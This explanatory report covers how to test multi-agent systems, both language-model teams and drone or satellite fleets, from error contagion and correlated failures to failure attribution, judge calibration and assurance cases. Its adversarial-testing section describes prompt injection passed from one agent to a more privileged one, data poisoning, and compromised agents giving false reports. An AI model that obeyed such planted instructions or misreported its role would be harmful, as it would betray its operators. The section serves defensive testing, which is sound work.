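Here β is the chance that a message containing the error persuades its reader, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. The spectral radius, ρ, is calculated from the map of who reads whom. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. If four of them exchange messages only with the fifth, ρ is 2. With δ at 0.2, an error grows in the fully linked team if β is above 0.05, and in the other team if β is above 0.1. The condition is not useful for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero but an error at the start can still reach the end. The researchers fitted the model to their observations and found δ between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped an error they had adopted.

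Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, varied the number of links between six copies of Grok 4.3. About a third of the agents that heard a false claim directly from its source adopted it, whether the source had two, four or five neighbours, so more neighbours meant more agents in error. On the 12 tasks that the researchers ran to the end, the claim reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two links and 33 per cent when each had four or five. The experiment is too small to set a limit on links, and fewer links also give agents fewer chances to correct one another.

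Whether agents correct a mistake matters at least as much as whether they make one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates with no injected faults, in which agents read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. In 94.9 per cent, the agents failed to recover from an error, and in 83.4 per cent something went wrong in how they reached agreement. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2 per cent also contained an error, but only 37 per cent contained a failure to recover. The language model that labelled the successful debates was not given their outcomes.

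In debates among agents using open-weight models, many of them small, increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions. These rates may not apply to stronger models.

### Faults that several agents share

Extra members protect a team only from faults that strike them separately. Suppose the fleet needs ten of its twelve satellites, and each works with probability 0.98. If failures are independent, the mission fails when three or more satellites fail:

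P = Σ C(12, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 3 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k satellites from twelve. The sum is about 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent. Now add a fault with a 1 per cent probability that stops all twelve at once, such as an error in a software update. The mission fails if this fault occurs, or if it does not and three satellites fail separately:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.0115

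The shared fault raises the chance of failure more than sevenfold, to 1.15 per cent. A thirteenth satellite would cut the independent part from 0.15 to 0.01 per cent, but the total would still be 1.01 per cent.

Testers would need to fly 299 missions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a fault even once. It is more practical to list everything that all the satellites depend on, such as the controller, the clock signal and the software version, and break each in turn on the ground. This shows what a shared fault would do, though not how often it will happen.

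For a team of language-model agents, the model is on that list. Suppose three agents vote on whether a change is safe, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a cause that misleads all three, the majority is wrong almost 6 per cent of the time. If all the errors are shared, the vote is no more reliable than one agent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds that the step that combines the votes can also fail, and that adding agents cannot make the team more reliable than that step.

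Agents' measured errors are far from independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents on the same model failed 39.4 and 37.2 per cent of missions. Both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Some of this overlap could come from one agent passing bad work to the other, but the shared model is the likelier cause because the pattern also appeared when the agents never saw each other's output. Using a different model for one agent weakened the correlation but did not remove it.

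Models from different companies also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models tend to be more strongly correlated. If the maintenance team's owner upgrades both the coders and the reviewer, the team may make fewer mistakes, but the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

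*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which showed that versions of a program written separately by human programmers can also fail together. Engineers had hoped that such versions would fail independently.

An owner can measure the overlap on the team's own work before choosing a reviewer. One measure, from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If at least one model is wrong on 60 test questions and both give the same wrong answer to 30 of them, the overlap is 50 per cent. Low overlap does not protect agents that all read the same faulty source, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out, so testers should also corrupt a shared log or document and count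 how many agents notice.

### Tests against an attacker

An attacker, unlike an accidental fault, can wait until the team is weakest. Testers therefore assess resistance to attack by concentrating on the worst cases they can find, such as a jammed link during a handover. DoD's guidebook includes adversarial testing in a project's test strategy, so planners have to allow for it early.

Jamming blocks radio links with interference. Testers can simulate it or reproduce it in a shielded room, where it doesn't disturb other radio users. They increase the interference until the fleet fails, and check that satellites that lose contact keep following their vessels.

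Poisoned data teaches an agent something false. The fleet's satellites accidentally learned to neglect small boats, and a smuggler might try to cause this deliberately. Testers add false records to a copy of the training data or memory, then measure how much the agent's behaviour changes and check whether anyone detects the records.

Another risk for language-model agents is that text they are meant to read, such as a bug report, may contain instructions from an outsider. One agent may pass these on to another with more permissions. Testers plant an instruction to do something harmless and easy to recognise, then record how far it spreads and whether any agent obeys it. They also give the team ordinary work with the same defences in place, because a team that rejected every unusual request would pass the attack test but be useless.

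Each of these tests assumes a particular attacker. Xie and colleagues built a defence that checks claims before agents pass them on, and it kept the final result free of the planted error in at least 89 per cent of runs. Their attacker knew the team's structure and could send it prompts, documents and messages, but could not change the agents' hidden instructions, run programs on their computers or tamper with training data. The result does not show whether the defence would work against an attacker who has stolen an operator's password. A test report should therefore state what access, knowledge, time and money the testers gave the attacker.

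The statistics used in reliability trials do not apply to attacks either, because they require cases chosen at random. A team that resists 59 attacks has shown only that it resists those 59. Attackers look for a method that works, and they can study the team's defences to find one.

For the same reason, a pass is valid only for a limited time. New methods of attack appear after the test, and a new model or tool can reopen a weakness that developers had fixed. Testers can repeat every past attack after each change, but they also need people free to invent new ones. The fleet's owner might treat a pass as valid for six months, or less if the baseline changes or researchers publish a new kind of attack that could affect the fleet. A successful attack in service would end the pass immediately, and the fleet would need an independent reassessment.

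## Finding which agent or interaction caused a failure

When a team fails in an ordinary trial, testers have to work back from the result to the cause, which is called failure attribution. Unlike with an injected fault, they do not already know which agent or link broke. Qi and colleagues point out that a small error, such as an invented fact or a misrouted message, can pass through several rounds of interaction, making its origin hard to find.

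### What to record

Testers can work only from what the team recorded at the time, so they have to choose the records before the trial.

| Record | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clock readings and message numbers | Satellite 7 sends message 41 at 12:00:05 | Which event came first? |
| Messages as sent and as received | The plan that left satellite 7 and the plan that reached satellite 8 | Did the message get lost or altered on the way? |
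| Everything an agent could see when it acted | The reviewer's instructions, message history and tool results | Did the agent have the information it needed? |
| Internal state | Satellite 8's list of covered vessels | What did the agent take to be true? |
| Versions | Software, model, instructions and tools | Which baseline failed? |
| Random seeds and model replies | The number that starts a program's random choices | Can testers repeat the run exactly? |

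Testers can rely on logged times to put events in order only if the agents' clocks agree. If satellite 8's clock is 3 seconds slow and a message from satellite 7 takes 1 second to arrive, satellite 8 will log the message as arriving 2 seconds before satellite 7 logs sending it. Numbering the messages helps because testers can match each receipt to its sending, which must have happened first. Fixing the random seed is often not enough to reproduce a run with language-model agents, since a model on a supplier's computers may give a different reply to the same request. Testers therefore save the replies and reuse them when they replay the run.

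In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these records help. They collected 220 failed runs from two agent teams and one single-agent system, and experts marked the component and step responsible for each failure. A language model that could search the complete records identified the right component in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. With only the agents' outputs, it identified the right component in 54 per cent and the right step in 17 per cent. Chen and colleagues also examined an older set of 184 failures whose logs contained only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably identify the source of at least 21 per cent of them.

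For physical machines, DoD's guidebook recommends cognitive instrumentation, which means building in tools that record how a machine perceives its surroundings, reasons and plans. These records are meant to help testers distinguish coding errors, poor algorithms, too little training data and faulty sensors, which can all look the same from outside. Suppose a satellite fails to report a small boat. If its camera image is sharp and its recognition software identified the boat, but its priority list ranks the boat 40th out of 42 targets, then the satellite has learned the wrong priority and the camera is not at fault. The guidebook also recommends that testers vary the conditions and watch how the internal records change.

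Designers have to pay for this instrumentation and build it in, and it can produce more data than anyone can read. DoD warns that the instrumentation may still not explain what an AI component did, and that there are few resources for it.

### From a failed run to its cause

In a fictional example involving the software-maintenance team, a customer reports that both invoices and refunds show the wrong tax after a change of country. The planner gives a coder a task that mentions only invoices. The coder corrects the invoices, and every automated test passes because none covers refunds. The reviewer has instructions to compare each change with the original report, but it reads only the planner's task and approves the change. The deployer releases it, and two days later the customer reopens the report.

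To reproduce the failure, the testers restore the code, models, instructions and memory from before it happened and give the team the same report 40 times. The team fails 12 times, and the testers need this 30 per cent failure rate to judge a repair later. Even if a repair did nothing, the team would still succeed ten times in a row about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰).

The testers then move down the hierarchy and run each agent alone on the inputs it received. The coder carries out its assigned task every time. The planner leaves out refunds in about a third of runs, and the reviewer usually doesn't open the original report. In the case of the fleet's lost tanker, neither satellite would fail alone, so the testers would have to go back to testing the pair and look for a fault in their interaction.

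**Isolate the faulty combination.** The testers next compare the 28 passing runs with the 12 failing ones.

| | Reviewer opened the report | Reviewer did not open it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner included refunds | 0 of 6 runs failed | 0 of 20 runs failed |
| Planner left out refunds | 0 of 2 runs failed | 12 of 12 runs failed |

Spectrum analysis turns such counts into a suspicion score for each event. One common formula is:

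score = F(e) / √(F × N(e))

Here F is the number of failing runs, F(e) is the number of those that contain event *e*, and N(e) is the number of all runs that contain it. The planner's omission occurs in 14 runs, including all 12 failures, and scores 0.93. The reviewer's omission occurs in 32 runs and scores 0.61. The combination of both omissions scores 1.00. Testers who scored only single events would rank the planner's omission first and might never look at the reviewer.

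Testers who control the conditions can start from a failing run and change one condition at a time, a simple form of what software engineers call delta debugging. Suppose a run from a covering array fails with a small boat, an overcast sky, two lost links and heavy traffic. If the fleet still fails in light traffic, but succeeds when the testers change any one of the other three conditions, the failure depends on the combination of the small boat, the overcast sky and the lost links.

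**Replay with one action changed.** Events that occur together need not cause one another, so the testers finish with counterfactual replay. They restore the team to its state just before one agent's action, substitute a better action, and let the later agents continue in a sandbox. As in fault injection, they also need a control run that keeps the original action.

| Action | Lasting fixes in 50 replays with the original action | Lasting fixes in 50 replays with a better action |
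|---|---|---|
| Planner writes the task | 8 | 46 |
| Coder writes the change | 5 | 41 |
| Reviewer gives its verdict | 0 | 43 |

If any one of the three had been corrected, the run would usually have succeeded. The coder did its assigned task, but it could also have fixed refunds. The first column also shows that later agents rarely make up for an earlier mistake.

The control can matter a great deal when testing a repair. In Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a program returned failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then reran them with the name of the check they had failed. This rescued 45 per cent of them, while the control, simply trying again, rescued 16 per cent.

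Unlike the Shapley value, replay can explain a single failure, but the result depends on what testers substitute during the replay. If replacing the planner's task with a perfect one written by a person prevents the failure, a better plan would have helped, but the planner may not have been able to produce one. Testers of the fleet can replay most failures only in simulation, so their results also depend on how realistic the simulator is.

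### Why more than one answer is defensible

Researchers use different rules to identify the cause, and these rules give different answers for this failure. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, which here was the planner's. Chen and colleagues consider a mistake recoverable while a later agent has the explicit job of catching it. They would blame the reviewer, because the team lost its last chance to recover when the reviewer approved the change. An engineer could also blame the handover, since the reviewer automatically received the planner's task but not the original report.

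Each answer suggests a repair. Better instructions for the planner would prevent this kind of omission. A reviewer that always reads the original report would also catch omissions that begin with a coder. Attaching the report to every change takes little effort and means the reviewer doesn't have to open it separately. Whichever repair the developers choose, testers rerun the 40 trials and keep the case as a regression test, which they repeat after later changes to check whether the fault has returned. If different suppliers provide the planner and the reviewer, the owner should write the rule for assigning blame into their contracts before anything fails.

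Experts disagree about real failures too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three specialists marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the steps that anyone marked, and only one specialist marked 56.1 per cent of them. The specialists often disagreed about the right approach. For example, one expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. When only one specialist marked a step, the other two may also have simply missed it, because the longer runs averaged 33 steps and took about half an hour each to mark.

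A shared definition of the decisive step seems to help experts agree. Chen and colleagues' experts all used the same one, and before they discussed any cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two studies asked different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. In and colleagues suggest using disagreement to set priorities, with developers first repairing the steps that every specialist marked.

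### Common types of failure

Testers who name failures consistently can count how often each kind occurs. The best-known list of failure types for language-model teams is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). Cemri and colleagues derived its 14 types from a close reading of 150 runs, then applied them to more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams.

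MAST sorts failures into three groups: system design issues, such as agents disobeying their task; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and task verification problems, which are missing or wrong checks. The tax failure belongs in the last two groups, because the planner withheld information and the reviewer's check was incomplete. Counting failures by type therefore cannot show which problem caused a particular failure.

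The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (κ), was 0.88. Kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 94 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is 0.88. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the 1,642 runs in the full collection, so this figure supports the definitions but not every label.

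The shares of the three groups are less settled. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.8 per cent for specification and design, 36.9 per cent for misalignment and 21.3 per cent for verification. These figures come from an early version with just over 200 runs, and according to *Maat* (2026), the latest revision has different percentages. The runs used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the shares may not hold for current models.

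MAST suits the maintenance team better than the fleet. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) explains that MAST is based on a study of agents that share a coordinator and workspace. Some of MAST's failure types, such as a lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private records. Other failures arise only between such agents, for example when one never discovers that another has the ability it needs.

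A common failure type may also be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other type. With one model, it appeared in 94 per cent of failed runs but also in 50 per cent of successful ones, so testers who read only failed runs would overestimate its importance.

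### How accurately programs find the cause

Reading logs takes so long that researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, built from failures of 127 agent teams. The paper compared language models that read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly halved it to narrow the search. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than guessing. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

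Better records have since raised these figures, although the cases differ between studies. In Chen and colleagues' study, a model given complete records and the correct answer to the task identified the responsible agent in 66 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 30 per cent. Without the correct answer, it scored 59 and 26 per cent. Replaying the suspected steps raised the step score from 30 to 33 per cent and barely changed the agent score. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In one system with a central coordinator, the model located 52 per cent of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8 per cent of those in the first third, where a planner's mistakes usually occur.

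Researchers disagree about why the scores are so low. Zhang and colleagues see fundamental limits in how language models search and reason about long logs, while In and colleagues blame benchmarks that accept only one answer. In's team ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model chose them, and compared that ranking with one from their specialists. Every model did far better than a random ranking. This is good evidence that models can produce a useful list of candidate steps, but a ranking can score well even if its first choice is wrong, so the low scores for finding one decisive step still stand. Both explanations are probably right. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still found that every method it compared had markedly more trouble identifying the step than the agent.

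Another approach is to have the agents themselves identify which of them caused the failure. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent wrote a report on its own conduct and that of the other agents, and then all the agents voted privately on which was at fault. In the full version, they also read one another's reports and asked questions before voting. On 121 Who&When cases, this version named the right agent 50 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 31 to 41 per cent for a single model that read the whole log. These teams had only two to four agents, so choosing one at random would succeed about 36 per cent of the time.

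The discussion did more harm than good. In a twelve-agent trading system with planted faults, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified the culprit in about 85 per cent of runs when they voted straight after writing their own reports. When they read one another's reports first, this fell to about 36 per cent. Most reports mentioned a strange but harmless data feed, and the agents began to blame the analyst that used it. Letting the agents question one another recovered only part of the loss. The version in which agents neither shared reports nor questioned one another beat the single model in all nine combinations of model and test.

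The maintenance team's testers could therefore collect five separate reports and votes. They should use the result only to choose what to check by replay, because an agent under an attacker's control could give false answers. Several simultaneous faults are also much harder to find than one. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic with two or more planted faults, the full version's best result was 29 per cent.

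### Language models as judges

Many of these methods use a language model as a judge to read a run and decide what went wrong. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite earlier research in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time on open-ended tasks, about as often as people agreed with one another. Judges score much lower on failed runs, so this agreement does not carry over to diagnosis.

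Judges can also consistently blame particular agents too rarely or too often. In the simulated clinic, a single judge almost never blamed the doctor whose diagnosis began the process. It found the exact fault in at most 2 of the 60 trials that involved the doctor, while the agents' votes found it in 15. In the trading system, judges wrongly named the same analyst in 36 to 68 of 85 trials, depending on the model. A judge that rarely blames the agent that starts the process would tend to miss the planner's part in the tax failure.

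Giving the judge less to read at once may help it identify errors more accurately. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge software-repair runs. When the model read whole runs, 7 per cent of the steps it marked as errors matched errors that people had marked, compared with 86 per cent when it judged each step separately. This measure does not count errors the judge missed, and the researchers, who work for Deepchecks, were testing their own framework. Judging steps separately also misses problems spread over many steps, such as repeated pointless searches. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, which reduces the judge's work differently. A language model writes rules that a correct run should obey, and AgentRx checks each step against them and gives the judge the list of violations.

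Testers need to calibrate a judge on runs that people have labelled before relying on it, because its accuracy may be much lower than they assume. The first analysis in Dubey's study assumed that the judge would catch 90 per cent of failures and raise false alarms on 2 per cent of healthy cases. On 161 labelled examples, it caught 54.8 per cent of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 5.2 per cent. It caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18 per cent of those with corrupted information.

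The maintenance team's testers could calibrate a judge as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the team's own runs and have two people label each one without seeing the judge's verdict. Add planted faults for any agent or type of failure that is rare in the sample.
2. Measure the judge's detection and false-alarm rates overall, then separately for each agent and type of failure.
3. Swap the agents' names and run the judge again. If the blame stays with a name and does not follow the behaviour, the judge is biased.
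4. Set the lowest acceptable rates in advance, and check them on labelled runs that nobody used to adjust the judge's instructions.
5. Repeat the calibration whenever the judge's model or the team's baseline changes.

Testers can then correct the judge's totals. If *q* is the share of runs it flags, *d* its detection rate and *a* its false-alarm rate, the estimated share of runs that really failed is:

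p = (q − a) / (d − a)

If a judge flags 15 per cent of the team's runs, the estimated share that really failed is about 15 per cent with the rates that Dubey first assumed and about 20 per cent with the measured rates. The correction improves the estimate of how many runs failed but does not identify the failures that the judge missed.

Combining judges from different companies can also help. For runs by a hand-built team, In and colleagues scored the judges' rankings of suspects on a scale from 0 to 1. The best single model, run three times, scored 0.44, and the best mix of three models, each run once, scored 0.50.

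Some checks need no judge. Dubey wrote a program that recalculated an agent's stated total from the agent's tool results. It caught 60 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. This kind of check works only where a rule defines the right answer, as the fleet's rule on confirmed handovers does.

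## Checking manufactured units and deciding to deploy

Testers trace and repair a team's failures on prototypes, but the owner will put other units into service. Those units may have less carefully aligned sensors, a substitute for a part that went out of stock, a converted model or an older version of the software. Production qualification testing has traditionally been part of developmental testing, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The report also found that the US Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI.

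### How small differences upset a team

In a fictional example, a satellite fleet's controller treats two sightings less than 2 kilometres apart as the same ship. A camera looking straight down from 600 kilometres places a ship about 1 kilometre from its true position if it points 0.1 degrees off. Engineers kept the error below 0.03 degrees on the prototypes, so two satellites' sightings of one ship never differed by more than about 630 metres. The factory allows errors of up to 0.1 degrees. If one satellite's camera points 0.1 degrees too far north and another's points 0.1 degrees too far south, their sightings of the same ship are 2.1 kilometres apart, so the controller counts two ships and sends a satellite to follow each.

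Both satellites passed inspection, and each position is accurate to well within the 3 kilometres that patrol crews need. A tolerance of 0.05 degrees would solve the problem, because two sightings of the same ship would then differ by at most about 1 kilometre. To set a tolerance for one unit, engineers have to work out how much measurements from two units at opposite ends of the tolerance range can differ.

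Mixed software versions can bring back a fault that developers have already repaired. If three of the twelve satellites miss the update that requires confirmed handovers, they can still lose a vessel the way the fleet lost its tanker. Of the 66 possible pairs of satellites, 30 include at least one of these three.

Some owners deliberately combine hardware and software from different suppliers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes a government-owned software architecture that runs on aircraft from several makers, with autonomy software from RTX Collins and Shield AI. Common interfaces let these components exchange data, but testers still have to check whether the components interpret it the same way.

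### Checking units against the baseline

Inspectors need a baseline that lists part numbers, software versions and an acceptable range for each measurement. If a unit does not match the baseline, an engineer either rejects it or decides which tests to repeat.

| Check | Satellite or drone | Software-maintenance team |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Parts, suppliers and software versions match the record | Code, model version, instructions, tool permissions and starting memory match the record |
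| Calibration | The camera measures targets at known positions | The agents complete standard tasks with known answers |
| Origin | The unit verifies the developer's signature on its software and model | The live system verifies the signature on the release |
| Comparison | The original and converted models process the same images | The old and new models handle the same bug reports |
| Team test | Production units work together | The installed release fixes planted bugs |

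A valid digital signature shows that a file came from the developer and has not changed since, but it doesn't show that the model works or that nobody tampered with its training data.

For the comparison, testers can use differential testing, which DoD lists in its 2024 manual among the methods for operational tests. They give similar programs the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. In another fictional example, the fleet's recognition model is right on 9,500 of 10,000 images before its developers compress it for the flight computer and on 9,460 afterwards, a loss of only 0.4 percentage points. Testers compare the results image by image and find that the compressed model gets 90 images right that the original got wrong, and 130 wrong that the original got right. Of those 130, 110 were small boats. Accuracy on the 500 small boats in the set has fallen from 90 to 69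 per cent.

#### Control charts for related measurements

A factory can use a control chart to tell ordinary variation from a change in its process. Workers plot a measurement from each unit in order of production and investigate any point beyond a limit, usually three standard deviations from the average. Lanus and colleagues cite a review of multivariate charts, which track several measurements at once, for methods of testing whether manufacturing is consistent.

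Separate charts can miss a bad combination. Heavier drones need more power to hover, so a factory would expect the two measurements to rise together. Hotelling's T² takes this into account. For two measurements with correlation *r*, where z₁ and z₂ are their distances from the average in standard deviations:

T² = (z₁² − 2rz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the correlation *r* between weight and power is 0.8. A drone that is two standard deviations above average in both has a T² of 4.4. One that is two standard deviations lighter than average but uses two standard deviations more power has a T² of 40. With a limit of 11.8, about three good drones in 1,000 would raise a false alarm, if the measurements follow a normal distribution and the factory knows their averages and spread accurately. The second drone is far over the limit, although it would pass if weight and power were checked on separate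 charts. It may have a damaged motor, and its battery would run down early, leaving its neighbours to cover its area.

The chart's average comes from the factory's own units. If all of them have the same error from the start, the process will look steady, so inspectors also compare the average with the prototypes' average.

Checks on individual units may still miss a difference that affects the team. Testers therefore build a team from production units, drawn at random from several batches, and repeat the coordination tests that the prototypes passed. A second team of units near opposite ends of their tolerances would be more likely to expose a problem like the duplicated ship. The fleet has only twelve satellites, so its testers can link all of them before launch.

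#### When a supplier changes a model

The maintenance team's developers can pin each agent to a model version, which means requesting that version by name instead of the newest one. They pin the release's other software dependencies in the same way. They then build the release twice from the same source and compare the digital fingerprints of the results. If the fingerprints differ, something outside the record has affected the build.

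An owner can't keep a model version pinned after the supplier withdraws it, so the owner needs time and money for repeat tests. Suppose the old model fixes 164 of 200 stored bugs and its replacement fixes 170. The replacement could have fixed 18 bugs that the old model missed and failed on 12 that the old model fixed. Some of these differences will be due to chance, so testers rerun those 12 bugs several times with both models and examine any loss that persists. They also repeat the handover tests, because the reviewer may interpret the new coder's messages differently.

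Developers can reduce retesting by keeping critical software separate from the rest, so that a change to noncritical code needs only a short test. DoD recommends this practice, called code isolation, in its guidebook on autonomous systems. In the maintenance team, developers can isolate the program that blocks unapproved releases, but not the planner's instructions, because every other agent works from the tasks that the planner writes.

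### Sampling a large order

Inspectors cannot put every unit of a large order through a long flight test. In acceptance sampling, they test a random sample and accept or reject the whole lot on the result. Suppose the coastguard orders 2,000 search drones for its patrol boats. Inspectors define what counts as a defect, draw 50 drones at random and accept the lot if at most one is defective. If *p* is the share of defective drones in the lot, the chance of acceptance is approximately:

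P = (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

The first term is the chance of finding no defective drones, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one.

| Defective drones in the lot | Chance that inspectors accept the lot |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 8 per cent |

If the coastguard can accept 2 per cent defective units, this plan wrongly rejects about one in four lots with that defect rate. Sampling 100 units and allowing up to three defective ones is better at accepting good lots and rejecting bad ones. It accepts 86 per cent of lots with 2 per cent defective units and only 4 per cent of lots with 8 per cent.

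The acceptable share of defective drones depends on team size. If 2 per cent of drones are defective, a third of randomly assembled teams of twenty would include at least one. If a single defective drone can spoil a search, the coastguard needs a stricter limit or a quick check of every drone.

Sampling reveals little about a defect that every drone shares. A test that triggers the defect will expose it in the first few drones, but all 50 will pass a test that doesn't, and so would all 2,000. For example, a software error that appears only when two drones claim the same search area will never occur in 50 solo flights, yet it could make a whole team fail together in service, as other common-cause failures do.

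Inspectors can also easily mistake an intermittent defect shared by every drone for a defect in a few of them. A lot in which 1 per cent of drones always fail has the same 91 per cent chance of acceptance as a lot in which every drone fails on 1 per cent of flights. Inspectors can retest any drone that fails. If it then passes repeatedly, the fault may be in all the drones, in which case removing that one will not help.

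### The assurance case

The results go to the person who decides whether to deploy the system, usually as an assurance case. DoD describes a common structure in which developers break a claim about the system into smaller claims, until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. They then give an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. They also record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false.

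The table sets out a fictional case for one claim about the fleet, that no satellite releases a suspicious vessel without a confirmed handover.

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works when messages get lost | A satellite that receives no confirmation keeps the vessel | Hazard analysis; a mathematical check of every sequence of messages between two satellites | Three satellites may exchange messages in a sequence that two cannot | Analysts extend the check to three |
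| The software follows the rule | A breach would appear in the logs, and testers created the conditions most likely to cause one | No breach in 50,000 simulated days or in trials of all 66 pairs of lost links | The simulator loses messages one at a time, but real interference causes bursts | Testers repeat the runs with bursts measured in flight |
| The satellites carry the tested software | All twelve match the baseline | Signature checks; a trial with all twelve linked on the ground | A later update may reach only some satellites | None yet |

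The last doubt is unresolved, so the owner has to decide whether to launch anyway. Until someone tests mixed versions, the ground crew could suspend handovers during updates and assign vessels by hand.

DoD warns that overall confidence in the case is hard to assess, though an owner may want a single figure for it. If reviewers were 95 per cent sure of each of the three smaller claims, multiplying the figures would give 86 per cent. That calculation assumes the claims fail independently, but a flaw in the simulator could undermine more than one.

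The main criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it is unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

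Defenders reply that engineers who never write down an argument have the same bias and leave outsiders nothing to examine. Recording defeaters is meant to counter the bias by making doubt part of the work. This reply is convincing only if someone other than the case's writers looks for doubts, because the writers may list only those they know how to answer. The fleet's independent evaluators could write down their own doubts before reading the developers' answers, and the owner could see any that remain open.

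### Task-based certification

Evidence may support some uses of a team well before it supports all of them. In task-based certification, officials approve a system for specific tasks and add others as evidence accumulates. DoD compares this to the way people qualify for one duty at a time.

In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu applied a process of this kind to flight data from an autonomous helicopter that had to choose a landing site on unprepared ground and land there. They proposed limits on factors such as the site's size and slope, based on a checklist that military pilots use. The software could make its own decisions within those limits and would revert to known behaviour if it reached one.

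The pass mark was 25 autonomous landings, with none aborted by the safety pilot because the software had broken a requirement. Between December 2017 and January 2018, the helicopter made 33 such landings in six flights. During some approaches, a member of the test team drove a golf cart into the landing area, and the helicopter broke off and flew its escape route. If the landings were independent, 33 successes out of 33 support a success rate of at least 91 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

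The count of aborted landings leaves out an important problem. On the first flight, the software chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people. Both met every written requirement, so neither counted as a violation, but the safety pilot took over and chose better spots. The helicopter then made 15 more flights in California, where Marines chose the landing areas to suit realistic missions. Costello and colleagues concluded that the software could do the task under controlled conditions but lacked a pilot's judgement in conditions its programmers had not anticipated.

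This was a research exercise with one aircraft, and it did not lead to a certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed the flights only with a qualified pilot on board. For a team, the task would also have to include coordination, such as several helicopters choosing sites that do not conflict.

### Releasing the team in stages

Regulators already consider operating area and team size when they approve groups of drones. The FAA's final approval for package delivery flights applies to a specific operating area. The FAA first allowed several commercial operators to share airspace near Dallas, where Zipline and Wing use a shared traffic-management system to keep their drones apart (FAA, 2024). Its proposal for a broader rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would make fleet size one of the factors that require a stricter certificate, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down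 the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Australia requires separate approval before one pilot controls several drones, even for light shows on predefined paths, according to CASA's *Flying multiple drones at once*.

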